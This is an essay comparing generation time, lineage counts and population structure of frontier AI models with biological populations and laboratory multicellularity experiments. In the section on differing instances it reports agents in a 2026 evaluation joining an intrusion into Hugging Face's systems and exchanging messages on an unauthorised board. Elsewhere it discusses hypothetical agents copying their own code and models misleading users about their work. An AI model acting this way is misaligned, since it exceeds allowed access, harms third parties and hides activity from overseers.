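# Generation time, lineage count and population structure of frontier AI models compared with biological populations

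## Evolutionary transitions and the population quantities behind them

Life on Earth has taken roughly 3.5 billion years to reach its present forms. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) attributes life's growing complexity to a small number of transitions in individuality, in which units that once reproduced separately came to reproduce as one new kind of individual, as cells did when they became the parts of animals and plants. Single-celled life exists in enormous numbers, with something like a million bacteria in a millilitre of ordinary seawater. A lineage of cells that divides once a day passes through more than 350 billion generations in a billion years.

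Frontier AI models, the most capable general AI models at a given date, have a very different demography. A handful of companies make nearly all of them, new releases come months apart, and large language models of the present kind have existed for less than ten years. A company that replaced its best model every six months would produce twenty models in a decade. But each model may run as many thousands of copies at once, so the population is also large if each copy is counted.

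Some biologists have asked whether AI systems might take part in a transition in individuality. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary microbiologist Rainey (2023) thinks a merger between humans and AI devices is likely. Biologists developed the theory behind such forecasts from work on bacteria, algae and ants. How much of it applies to models from a few companies depends on quantities from population genetics, mainly generation time and the number of members of the population that leave offspring.

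### What counts as a transition

West and colleagues set two conditions for an evolutionary transition. Units that could once replicate independently can afterwards do so only as parts of a larger unit, and conflict within that larger unit is slight enough that biologists can treat it as an organism with its own reproductive interests.

The eukaryotic cell, which has a nucleus and is shared by animals, plants and fungi, meets both. It most likely began as a partnership between a bacterium and an archaeon, a member of another ancient group of single-celled organisms. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and can no longer live outside it. Most estimates of the date fall between 1.5 and somewhat over 2 billion years ago. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets a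 minimum age, because it reports that eukaryotes had already taken in a second kind of bacterium more than 1.03 billion years ago. That bacterium was the ancestor of the structures that carry out photosynthesis in algae and plants.

Multicellularity evolved independently at least sixteen times, by an estimate cited in *The Major Transitions in Evolution—A Philosophy-of-Science Perspective* (Okasha, 2022). Animals arose from one of these origins more than 540 million years ago, probably between 600 and 800 million years ago. According to West and colleagues, the full transition has happened only where daughter cells stay together after division, making the whole body a clone. Slime moulds instead form bodies from separate cells that gather under harsh conditions, and these cells can still live alone for many generations.

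Insect colonies are the youngest of the standard examples, though the oldest termite and ant societies date back more than a hundred million years. In a honeybee hive or a leaf-cutter ant nest, the workers raise the queen's offspring and the colony reproduces as a unit. West and colleagues count a social species as having made the transition only if its members depend on one another and have little conflict. They exclude social aphids, which have little internal conflict but can breed without their soldiers, and *Melipona* bees, which depend on one another but have too much conflict.

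Biologists call a merger of unlike partners, such as the bacterium and archaeon that formed the eukaryotic cell, an egalitarian transition. They call a union of relatives, such as the cells of a body or the insects in a colony, a fraternal transition. Because relatives share genes, they have an evolutionary reason to cooperate that a bacterium and an archaeon lack.

### From the 1995 list to new individuals

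The idea took its familiar form in 1995, when the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published the book *The Major Transitions in Evolution* and a short version in *Nature*, *The major evolutionary transitions* (Szathmáry and Maynard Smith, 1995). In the short version, they argued that theory gives no reason to expect lineages to grow more complex over time. They suggested that some lineages had done so through a series of transitions, which might each have involved a change in how organisms store and transmit information. *Early evolution without a tree of life* reproduces their list, which has eight entries: replicating molecules in compartments, chromosomes, DNA and protein in place of RNA, eukaryotes, sexual populations, multicellular life, colonies, and human societies.

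This list mixes two kinds of change. One is a change in how information is transmitted. The other, which Maynard Smith and Szathmáry observed in many of their cases, is that formerly independent units come to replicate only as parts of a larger whole. The second kind occurred with chromosomes, eukaryotes and colonies, but not with human language. Critics complained that the list lacked unity, and Okasha recommends keeping only the cases in which a new higher-level unit evolves out of free-living ones, which removes the genetic code, the switch from RNA to DNA, sex and language. Among his reasons are that the notion of a change in "the way in which genetic information is transmitted" is murky, and that the remaining events are similar enough that a general theory of them might be possible.

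In *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (2015), Szathmáry himself revised the list, dropping sex as a separate entry and adding the origin of plastids (the photosynthetic bodies just mentioned), but he kept both ideas. He defends this by arguing that they tend to occur together. For example, a body with different tissues needs a new inheritance system so that when a liver cell divides, its daughters are also liver cells.

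The narrower definition of a transition is more useful for a comparison with AI. AI systems store and transmit information in a new way, so they would arguably meet the broad definition whatever their population figures. The narrow definition requires a new reproducing unit, though not necessarily a living one. Clarke (2014), in *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, defines a transition as a change in the hierarchical level at which natural selection operates on a population. Her definition applies whatever the members are made of, but it requires a population of the right sort.

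### Darwinian populations

A Darwinian population is a set of things that vary, pass their variations on to offspring, and differ in reproductive success because of those variations. All three conditions must hold together. If the members are identical, selection cannot favor some over others. If offspring do not resemble their parents, the effects of selection in one generation are lost in the next. If the variations do not affect reproduction, the population may change but will not adapt.

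Rainey uses the honeybee to show how Darwinian populations nest inside one another. Colonies differ, they found daughter colonies, and a daughter colony resembles its parent because it descends from a single queen. Colonies therefore form a Darwinian population, as do the bees within them and the cells within each bee. Selection at one level can work against selection at another. For example, a mutation that lets a cell ignore the signals to stop dividing gives that cell many descendants for a while, but it also gives the animal a tumour.

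Rainey argues that a group of cells does not automatically inherit its members' capacity to evolve. A clump of cells does not necessarily leave offspring clumps, or offspring that resemble it, so the origin of group reproduction needs its own explanation. In some cases, he argues, the surroundings or an experimenter can supply group reproduction from outside. Similarly, AI files are easy to copy, but that alone does not make a company's products, or a team of AI agents, a Darwinian population.

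### Ten marbles

A bag of marbles can illustrate the quantities that govern such a population. The bag starts with five red and five blue marbles. Someone draws a marble, records its colour and puts it back, ten times. They then replace the bag with a new one containing ten marbles that match the ten recorded colours. Each replacement of the bag is one generation, and the time between replacements is the generation time. The census size is the number of marbles in the bag, here ten.

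Neither colour has an advantage, yet the new bag holds five of each only about one time in four. About one time in three, the split is seven to three or more lopsided. This is drift, a change in the make-up of a population through chance in which members leave offspring. Drift favours neither colour, but with enough refills the bag ends up all red or all blue. After that, only a mutation, a marble changing colour by accident, could bring back the lost colour. Drift is slower in a larger bag. With a thousand marbles, 500 of each colour, the number of reds changes by more than fifty in fewer than two refills out of a thousand.

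Census size can be a poor guide to the strength of drift. Suppose someone takes two marbles at random from the original bag and makes all ten draws from that pair. The new bag still holds ten marbles, but in four cases out of nine the pair will be the same colour, and the other colour will vanish at once. On average, variation is now lost as fast as in an ordinary bag of two. The effective population size (Ne) is the size of an idealised population that would lose variation by chance as fast as the real one does, and here it is two. Ne falls far below the census size whenever a few members leave most of the offspring. A founder effect is the lasting influence of the accidental traits of the few individuals that started a population. For example, if both marbles in the pair happen to have a scratch, and scratches are copied along with colour, every later marble will have one too.

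If each red marble is now ten per cent more likely to come up than each blue one, that proportional advantage is the selection coefficient, *s*. Its value here is 0.1, which is large by the standards of natural populations. In the bag of ten, the advantage adds on average about a quarter of a red marble per refill, while chance routinely shifts the count by one or two. In the bag of a thousand, it adds 24 red marbles, against a typical chance swing of about 16. With a million marbles, the gain is nearly 24,000 and the swing about 500. The advantage is the same in every bag, but an observer would have trouble noticing it in the smallest one.

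### How developers make, run and retire a frontier model

A developer starts with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which begin as random values. To train the network from scratch, the developer has it predict what comes next in a vast body of text, often with images as well, and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. For a frontier model, this takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. The developer then trains it further on worked examples, ratings of its answers, and tasks such as programming problems where a computer can check the result. A model made by modifying an existing one in this way is called a derivative, and one base model can have a great many derivatives.

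After testing a model, the developer releases it, usually by keeping the weights and selling access over the internet. Some developers instead publish the weights, so anyone can download and modify them. To serve users, the developer loads the same weights onto many machines, and each running copy is called an instance. Instances hold different conversations, but these do not ordinarily change the weights, so a conversation can affect a later model only if the developer adds a record of it to new training data. When a successor is ready, the developer moves users to it and eventually switches off the old model, perhaps keeping the weights in storage, though any copies people have made of published weights remain.

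It is hard to say where in this sequence anything reproduces. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes systems like present language models as having "persistence without descent", meaning that developers retrain and update them and improvements accumulate, but the systems do not reproduce independently. This seems a fair description of a product line, but it fits less well with derivatives, which inherit a parent model's weights, or with successors that reuse its code and data. Population figures also vary widely depending on what is counted. For example, ten thousand instances of one model are a large population but contain only one variant.

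### Which predictions depend on the numbers

Some parts of transitions theory do not include population size. Under Hamilton's rule, the standard account of why relatives help one another, selection favours helping when *rB − C* > 0, where *C* is the cost to the helper, *B* the benefit to the recipient and *r* their relatedness. The rule gives the direction of selection, but not the strength of random drift or how long the process will take.

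The waiting time for a rare evolutionary step depends on how many reproductions occur in a given period. Suppose a step requires an accident that has a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening each time a member of the population reproduces. A population of a billion cells dividing daily can expect the accident about once every thousand days. A population of ten that reproduces twice a year would wait fifty billion years on average. This comparison assumes that the chance per reproduction is the same in both populations, which is doubtful if one of them changes by design. The biological record does suggest long waits. Mills and colleagues take five events that others have proposed as improbable steps on the way to humans, from the origin of life to *Homo sapiens*, and find that they are 0.84 billion years apart on average. However, only three of the five are major transitions, and Mills and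 colleagues doubt that the steps were improbable.

Whether selection can act on groups also depends partly on their number and size. Okasha notes that for a group to evolve its own adaptations, selection between groups has to outweigh selection within them. Szathmáry uses a model of the first cells to explain how this can happen. Each cell contains a few copies of several genes that depend on one another, but some genes copy themselves faster than others, so the mixture within a cell tends to become unbalanced. When a cell divides, its gene copies go to the two daughters at random, so some daughters get a good balance, grow well and divide again. Drift within cells thus produces the differences between cells that selection can act on. Szathmáry says this is effective when the groups are small compared with the number of groups, nothing migrates between them, and each has a single parent.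 The condition on migration looks demanding, because *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports simulations in which even a small amount of movement between groups substantially reduced the division of labour that evolved. An analyst applying this to AI has to decide what the groups are, how many exist, and how freely data, code and staff move between them.

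West and colleagues divide a transition into the formation of a cooperative group and its later transformation into an integrated organism, with specialised parts that cannot do without each other. Small advantages matter in the second stage because the first steps towards specialisation may bring only a slight gain. Selection favours specialisation when a member that puts more effort into a task gets a more than proportional return. *Rapid Transition towards the Division of Labor via Evolution of Developmental Plasticity* (Gavrilets, 2010) models how a colony of identical cells evolves into a fully differentiated organism. The course of that evolution depends on the size of the advantage, the mutation rate, the fitness lost by being able to develop in more than one way, and the number of cells in the colony. A variant that is one per cent better and already common will almost certainly keep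 spreading in a very large population, but among ten lineages it can vanish within a few generations and be replaced by a slightly harmful one.

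## What reproduces: instances, models, lineages or developers

In September 2026 OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. An agent is an instance that works through a task over many steps with little supervision. If all the agents used the same weights, they could count as 10,000 individuals or as one. Lo and Zhao (2026), who cite the figure in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, treat each instance as an individual and define a lineage as a set of instances that share weights and an inherited tendency to behave in a certain way. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats the whole trained model as the organism. Either choice can work, but a calculation that assumes one cannot use a population size based on the other.

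### Counting instances

Even the number of instances depends on what counts as an instance. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers whether the individual in a language model could be the hardware that runs the model or the model as it runs in a single conversation. These counts differ because one graphics chip can process many conversations in parallel. A conversation can also involve more than one model, for example when a service switches from its standard model to one that reasons for longer. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes another candidate, a system that holds a conversation together through its transcript, prompts, settings, memory and tools, whichever models produce the replies. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which deals with legal liability, considers whether agents from different companies that pursue the same goal should count together.

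If sixty people hold a hundred conversations with one model on one server, the count is sixty, a hundred or one, depending on whether we count users, conversations or running processes. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts from the user's side, so a model that plays a hundred virtual friends on one cluster of chips counts as a hundred. He forecasts that by the early 2030s there could be hundreds of millions of "digital minds", meaning systems with traits such as stable goals and a consistent personality. Because the forecast covers only systems with such traits, it can't be used to estimate how many instances run today.

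OpenAI's 10,000 is one of a few figures companies have given for their own agents. Anthropic reported about 30,000 at a time on one internal platform in September 2026, and Lo and Zhao also cite an OpenAI evaluation earlier that year with roughly 1,200. All three figures exclude conversations with the public, so the industry's total must be larger, probably by a wide margin.

Instances of one model receive different tasks, and they also differ by chance because a model usually picks its words partly at random. In Lo and Zhao's mathematical model, each individual takes action *a* with probability *f* and otherwise takes action *b*. Two individuals with an *f* of 0.7 may therefore act differently, but their offspring will all inherit an *f* of 0.7, whichever action the parent took.

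An instance's offspring are harder to identify. Each new instance comes from the stored weights rather than from a running instance, so an instance that does excellent work gets no more copies than one that fails. The 10,000 agents are therefore more like siblings than like many generations of a family.

### Dandelions, aphids and a million copies

Biologists have a similar problem counting individual plants. Hundreds of quaking aspens that look like separate trees can be shoots from one root system. Botanists call each shoot a ramet and the whole genetic individual a genet. In "What Are Dandelions and Aphids?" (1977), the biologist Daniel Janzen extended this way of counting to organisms that are not physically connected. Dandelions can make seeds without sex, and aphids go through asexual phases in which a mother's eggs are genetic copies of her. Janzen argued that for evolutionary purposes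 the individual is the entire clone. He called the dandelion "a very large tree with no investment in trunk, major branches, or perennial roots". In his account, its drifting seeds are parts that move, its young plants are parts that grow, and its dying plants are parts that it loses.

The philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, sets out the reasoning that makes this view attractive. An oak is one individual, and an aspen grove differs from it mainly in its shape and in having its connections underground. A violet's shoots grow in the same way as the aspen's, but their connections are thinner and break easily. If the connections do not matter, then a clone of dandelions, which has none, could also count as one individual.

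He rejects the conclusion because, if offspring must differ genetically from their parents, a bacterium that divides without mutating has only grown. One strain could then outcompete another in a dish because it tolerates a toxin, without any natural selection having occurred. He also doubts that clones are as uniform as the argument requires. Human cells pick up about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ mutations per DNA letter at each division, and each cell has about 6 × 10⁹ letters, which gives 1.8 new mutations per division. Two cells in one body whose common ancestor lived forty divisions ago will differ at about 2 × 40 × 1.8 = 144 places. *Was Dan Janzen (1977) right about aphid clones being a "super-organism"* likewise notes that Janzen's view assumes strict genetic fidelity within a clone.

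On Janzen's view, a developer that starts a million identical instances has made one individual grow. Godfrey-Smith's view is more permissive because he takes reproduction to concern particular, countable things, and two exact duplicates are still two things. He adds that ramets can evolve if they vary, differ in how many further ramets they produce, and pass on their differences. Instances with identical weights have no inherited differences for selection to act on. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, similarly place most computer viruses among the marginal cases of natural selection, because the viruses multiply at different rates but have no source of mutations.

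Janzen's picture arguably suits software better than aphids, because computers can copy a file exactly. But if two models compete for the same chips, and customers' preferences raise one model's share of the instances from half to nine tenths, selection has favoured that model. The number of instances then measures how common each model is, as a cell count does for bacterial strains. Within one model, an increase to a million identical instances is best treated as growth, and the developer can switch them all off with one decision.

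### When instances differ

One objection is that instances of a model are not identical. Each works from its own prompt, which contains instructions and other text. Some keep memory files from earlier sessions, and some run with a small set of added weights that adapt the model to a customer or a task. After a year of different use, two assistants built on the same model could behave quite differently. Shiller lists an idiosyncratic personality and the ability to learn among the traits that would lead people to see AI systems as separate individuals.

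But these differences matter for evolution only if something copies them. Suppose an agent finds a quicker way to search a database and writes it in a memory file. If the system deletes the file when the task ends, the discovery has no descendants. If other agents load the file, and agents load useful files more often than useless ones, then memory files vary, pass on their contents and differ in success. The file is then the reproducing unit, and the instances are more like its hosts. Similarly, a set of added weights has an offspring if someone copies it and trains the copy further.

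Evidence from 2026 shows that content can pass between running agents. Lo and Zhao report that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the OpenAI evaluation took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. This exchange falls short of inheritance because a message can change what its reader does for an hour and then vanish, and a count of messages does not show whether agents with better messages had more successors.

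Rainey describes a hypothetical arrangement that would meet the requirement, in which society gives each child an AI device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. The new device would therefore inherit whatever made the parents' devices distinctive. He thinks AI devices need no form of reproduction beyond this simple copying. He also notes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that families already hand on phones, subscriptions and data.

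### Released models

At the next level, the individual is a released model with its weights fixed. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* lists three ways such a model can reproduce. A developer can fine-tune it (train a copy a little further), distil it (train another model to imitate its outputs), or train the next generation, perhaps with changes to the design, the data or the training objective. Models vary in their weights and behaviour, and they inherit either a parent's weights or parts of its method and data.

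The same paper argues that models form a Darwinian population if they meet the usual conditions over a period, but whether a given set of products does so is an open question. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion paper, similarly treats the configuration of a model or agent as the inherited material and one cycle of improvement as a generation.

A base model is hard to count as the offspring of an earlier model because its weights start out random, so it contains no part of any earlier model. The philosopher James Griesemer holds that offspring must be made from parts of their parents. Godfrey-Smith's counterexample is retroviruses such as HIV, which plainly evolve even though an infected cell makes both the RNA and the protein of each new virus particle. He calls this formal reproduction because the parent determines the offspring's structure but supplies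 none of its matter.

In a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), Daniel Dennett imagined a couple who have their genomes sequenced and use a computer program to combine the sequences as sex cells would. A laboratory then builds the resulting DNA and places it in an egg. Godfrey-Smith accepted that the child would be the couple's offspring, but denied that inheritance in general is a matter of transmitting information. By the same reasoning, a new base model could be the offspring of an older one if engineers used the older model's code and outputs to shape it. The influence has to be substantial, so the case for descent is weak if the new model's makers borrowed only a method for cleaning data.

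Another difficulty is that replacing a model with a single successor may not count as reproduction. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, distinguishes reproduction from metamorphosis partly by whether multiplication is possible. A caterpillar can become only one butterfly. If no parent can have more than one offspring, some can leave more offspring than others only if the others leave none, which shrinks the population. The same is true of models when a developer retires each one as its single successor arrives. Ten successive versions may therefore be more like one organism changing form than like ten generations of a population. Derivative models don't have this problem, because one base model can have hundreds of derivatives while another has none.

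### Godfrey-Smith's graded criteria

The hard cases above led Godfrey-Smith to treat both Darwinian populations and reproduction as matters of degree. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists his five main measures for a population:

- the fidelity of inheritance
- the abundance of variation
- the strength of competition between members
- the smoothness of the link between traits and success, so that small changes in a trait have small effects
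- the dependence of reproductive success on members' intrinsic traits

The most useful properties here are copying fidelity and how much reproductive success depends on members' traits. When fidelity is very low, copying errors destroy adaptations faster than selection can accumulate them. When success hardly depends on members' traits, the result is drift.

Three further measures apply to collectives, such as bodies made of cells. A bottleneck is a narrow stage in the life cycle, sometimes a single cell, from which the new individual grows. A small mutation at that stage can affect everything that follows. A germ line is a set of parts that specialise in reproduction, like the cells that produce eggs and sperm. Integration is the degree to which the parts work together and divide labour. Godfrey-Smith scores each measure as 0, ½ or 1. Humans score 1 on all three. An oak scores lower on the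 germ line because its parts are much less specialised for reproduction, and an aspen that sends up shoots also has a wider bottleneck.

He cautions that these three measures do not seem to help with what he calls scaffolded reproducers, which rely on outside machinery to copy them, as viruses and genes do. Models belong in that group because they depend on developers' computers. The measures still give a useful analogy if the stored weights stand for the germ line and the running instances for the rest of the body. The scores below are rough judgements based on that analogy.

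| | Fidelity | Success depends on own traits | Bottleneck | Germ line | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | High | Low | High | Low | High |
| Derivative | High to intermediate | Intermediate | High | High | High |
| New base model | Intermediate to low | Intermediate | Low | Low | High |

An instance is an exact copy that starts from one file. Whether it keeps running depends mostly on demand, and it does not start a new lineage. A derivative model comes closest to an organism. It starts from one set of stored weights, so a change to those weights reaches every instance that later runs them, while the parent's running instances normally contribute nothing. Its success depends partly on how well it performs and partly on matters such as price and its maker's reputation. A new base model has no comparable bottleneck, because developers bring together code, data and know-how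 from many sources to build it. It also lacks a clear germ line, because developers can train it on text that earlier models produced while serving users.

O'Connor doubts that one number can capture such properties, and the table supports her view. Fidelity can differ from trait to trait, so a derivative may keep nearly all of its parent's knowledge of chemistry but lose its manner of speaking. Integration is high for a network's weights, which cannot work separately, but would be low for a model's instances, most of which never interact. Boudry and Friederich apply Godfrey-Smith's framework to AI and stress a dimension the table omits, namely how far intelligent agents direct the process. They argue that the more engineers plan the changes and choose which models to keep, the less the process resembles standard natural selection, even if models are copied accurately and compete hard. They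 compare it to animal domestication.

### Lineages and developers

The number of lineages depends on how finely one divides the family tree. Godfrey-Smith points out that every branch of an old oak is a separate evolutionary lineage, because its growing tip collects its own mutations and makes its own pollen. Counting only the main limbs gives a few lineages, while counting the twigs gives thousands. Similarly, a base model and its derivatives can count as one lineage or as hundreds. Lineages vary in their design, training data and accumulated methods, which later models inherit from earlier ones. A lineage reproduces when it splits and both branches continue, but it can also succeed just by lasting. Dennett complains that Godfrey-Smith pays too little attention to this difference between persisting and multiplying. Borrowing complicates the count further. Boudry and Friederich expect improvements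 to spread across lineages and tangle the branches, which would leave fewer independent lineages than product names.

Developers also vary in money, staff and methods, and they keep many of these characteristics from year to year. However, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* notes that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. The nearest equivalent is employees leaving to start a rival and taking their working methods with them, as the founders of Anthropic did when they left OpenAI. Rainey suggests that AI could make company reproduction more regular. If a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of deciding were held in portable AI systems, someone could copy those systems into a new setting and recruit new people around them. The new firm would then resemble its parent in ways it could pass on. Without something like this, a developer's success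 consists mostly of growth and survival.

Only the instance figures in the table below are reported counts. The others are rough estimates that assume six frontier developers, each releasing two frontier models a year.

| Level | What counts as an offspring | Order of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | Another running copy of the stored weights | At least tens of thousands at once | Roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents on one problem, cited by Lo and Zhao; about 30,000 agents on one Anthropic platform |
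| Released frontier models | A derivative, or a successor that reuses data and methods | Tens | Estimate: 6 developers × 2 models a year × 3 years = 36 |
| Lineages | A branch that continues alongside its parent line | About ten | Estimate: one or two main lines per developer, before any allowance for borrowing |
| Developers | A new firm that carries on an older firm's methods | Fewer than ten | Estimate: the handful of companies that make nearly all frontier models |

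## Counting generations instead of years

Six developers might each release six frontier models in three years, for a total of 36. If each new model descends only from the same developer's previous one, each line of descent is six models long, or five generations. The distinction between models and generations matters because selection accumulates small improvements over successive rounds of reproduction. Models developed in parallel give selection more variants to choose from but don't add rounds.

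### The argument from generation time

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that the number of generations, rather than absolute time, determines how much natural selection can change a population. Biological selection often takes hundreds or thousands of years to change a population noticeably, and a human generation lasts decades. He suggests that AI systems could pass through several generations within minutes and millions or billions in a human lifetime. Over eighty years, a million generations would mean one every 42 minutes, and a billion would mean one every 2.5 seconds.

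These speeds come from a scenario that Hendrycks calls hypothetical. In it, competition pushes companies to hand more and more decisions to AI agents, until agents run the projects that develop new agents. They copy their own code and edit the copies, eventually hundreds or thousands of times an hour. This speed depends on AI systems taking over the work of making their successors, and on each successor being quick to make. Editing a file takes far less time than training a frontier model, but people or AI systems still have to test whether the edited version works better, and testing it on a long task can't take much less time than the task itself.

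Hendrycks also defines descent broadly, requiring only that each version resemble the one before it. A model trained from scratch can therefore inherit from an earlier one through reused designs, data and training environments. He bases this definition on the Price equation, a general formula for how a trait's average value changes, which requires similarity between successive versions but not copying. One of his examples is the web browser, which developers patch every week and change more deeply from year to year. A browser therefore has about fifty generations a year or one, depending on which changes count as a new generation.

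The philosopher Maarten Boudry, whose work with Friederich compares AI development to domestication, gives a much larger number. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), he accepts that natural selection in the wild could produce unified AI systems with their own drives and an instinct for self-preservation, but he expects this only "after millions of rounds of selection and reproduction". He does not derive the number, and he probably means "very many".

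Hendrycks could accept that figure and reply that fast agents, at a thousand generations an hour, would reach a million in six weeks. Boudry's stronger point is that, however many generations pass, a deployed language model gains no future copies by deceiving someone, whereas a gene's effects change how common the gene becomes. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who observes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures rather than on whole systems that struggle to survive.

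Hendrycks notes that merely appearing useful can make a product more likely to be adopted. A model that misleads its users about the quality of its work might therefore keep more customers, and its developer might use the same training method for the next model. But this feedback depends on the developer's decisions, and each round may take months.

### Bacterial and human clocks

The best-known generation count in experimental evolution comes from a project that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. As he explains in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, researchers move one per cent of each population into fresh medium every day, and the bacteria grow until they run out of glucose. Each population must grow a hundredfold to recover its former size. Because the number of cells doubles with each generation, this takes log₂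 100 ≈ 6.64 generations a day, the figure given in *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli*.

The experimenters' dilution sets this rate. If they transferred a tenth of each population instead of a hundredth, the same bacteria would go through only 3.3 generations a day. Interruptions also slow the count. When the Barrick Lab announced in *80,000 Generations* that the experiment had reached that milestone, one population was 2,500 generations behind and another was 500 behind because of past contamination.

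Texas Scientist's *A 75,000–Generation Contrast* compares the first 75,000 bacterial generations with the 1.5 million years since human ancestors were learning to control fire. This implies 20 years per human generation. Geneticists often assume 25 to 30 years, in which case 75,000 generations would take about two million years. The magazine uses the comparison to convey how far the bacteria have evolved, but equal numbers of generations don't necessarily produce equal amounts of change.

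### Multicellularity in the laboratory

In the fossil record, animals appear billions of years after the first life, but laboratory experiments suggest that the first steps towards multicellularity can be quick. Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, began with ten populations of single-celled baker's yeast. Every day they let each tube stand for 45 minutes, then moved only the bottom hundredth of the liquid into fresh medium. After a week they replaced the standing period with a short spin in a centrifuge. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so both methods favoured yeast that formed them. After 60 transfers, snowflake-shaped clusters dominated all ten populations. Including a second experiment, snowflake yeast evolved in all fifteen populations within 60 days.

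A snowflake forms because daughter cells stay attached to their mothers after division, so its cells are close relatives. Ratcliff and colleagues next tested whether selection could act on whole clusters. They gave nine new populations 5, 15 or 25 minutes to settle before each of 35 transfers. The populations given five minutes evolved to settle 20 per cent faster than the others, and their clusters grew to more than twice the ancestral size before reproducing. In the original populations, some cells also evolved to die early, which created weak points where a cluster could release offspring. These cells never made up more than two per cent of the total.

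Ratcliff and colleagues counted transfers instead of generations, but their result took fewer than 300 generations according to Herron, Borin and colleagues (2019) in *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation*. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* applied the same method to another yeast and estimated 6.7 generations a day, or about 400 in 60 days. Clusters had appeared in all ten of its populations after 70 generations. Clusters reproduce more slowly than their cells. One that Ratcliff and colleagues filmed grew for 300 minutes, through numerous cell divisions, before releasing its first offspring.

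In *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023) selected snowflake yeast for larger size over 600 daily rounds, or about 3,000 cell generations. Of the fifteen populations, five did not use oxygen, five depended on it, and five could use it but lived mainly on sugar. In all five populations that did not use oxygen, the clusters grew from about 100 cells to about 450,000 and became visible to the naked eye. Their cells grew longer and their branches became entangled, so clusters that had been weaker than gelatin became as tough as wood.

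The other ten populations stayed microscopic after the same 600 rounds. Bozdag and colleagues attribute this to oxygen, which cannot easily reach the middle of a large cluster. Growing larger was therefore a disadvantage only for yeast that used oxygen. Since all fifteen populations faced selection for size and started out forming clusters in the same way, the experiment is good evidence that the number of generations alone does not determine the outcome.

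Herron and colleagues used a more natural form of selection, exposing five populations of a single-celled green alga, *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, to a single-celled predator that filters small prey from the water. After 50 weeks, or about 750 generations, two of the five had evolved multicellular forms, while the populations kept without predators had not. The new forms persisted for four years without predators. In a later test with a different predator, single-celled strains suffered about two and a half times as much predation as multicellular ones.

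Chance seems to have played a larger part here than in the yeast experiments. Three populations did not become multicellular, and in the two that did, some strains kept the single-celled life cycle. Herron and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment that selected the same alga for settling, in which only one of ten populations evolved multicellular forms. *The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity* reports that this alga evolved heritable cell groups within 500 generations with another predator.

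### Ten generations of bacterial mats

Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, counted generations of groups of cells. They studied the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which can acquire mutations that make its cells produce glue and form a mat at the surface of the liquid, where they have access to oxygen. Making glue slows a cell's growth, so further mutants that live in the mat without making any, called "cheats", can spread. If cheats become too common, the mat collapses.

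The researchers used the cheats to reproduce the mats. Each mat grew for six days and had to produce some cheats while staying intact. The researchers then moved only the cheats to a new tube, where some had to mutate back into glue-makers within three days. A single colony of the most common glue-maker founded the next mat, completing a cycle that counted as one generation.

In a first trial, 120 separate lines went through this cycle, and all had died out by the sixth generation. For the main experiment, the researchers divided 120 lines into fifteen populations of eight. When a line failed, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving line from the same population. About five of the eight lines failed in each generation, so selection between lines was severe.

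After ten generations, every population still contained living lines. The evolved lines left more offspring mats than their ancestors did, although each mat contained fewer cells. Hammerschmidt and colleagues interpret this as group fitness decoupling from cell fitness, which theorists expect during a transition in individuality. In the most successful line, a mutation had turned one gene into a switch that made the change between glue-makers and cheats faster and more reliable. This line's descendants took over all eight places in their population. When the researchers instead founded each new mat directly from glue-making cells, the two kinds of fitness did not decouple.

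Ten generations is close to the number of main releases some AI developers have made since 2023. But the experiment had 120 lines at a time, and each generation included nine days of bacterial growth and mutation in the tubes, during which much of the evolution took place.

### What the experiments leave out

These experiments began with cells that had already evolved for billions of years. A single mutation that disables the gene *ACE2* turns ordinary yeast into snowflake yeast, and according to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* this can happen in as little as seven days. Bozdag and colleagues deleted the gene before their experiment began. The ancestors of Herron's algae could already form temporary clumps under some conditions. *Multicellular group formation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* describes the yeast experiments as artificial systems that show how much genetic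 capacity for simple multicellularity already existed.

They also cover only the beginning of a transition. When Ratcliff and colleagues separated a snowflake's cells with enzymes, each cell grew a new cluster, so the cells did not depend on one another as an animal's cells do. The same researchers note that the known transitions to complex multicellularity, with clearly different kinds of cells, took millions of years.

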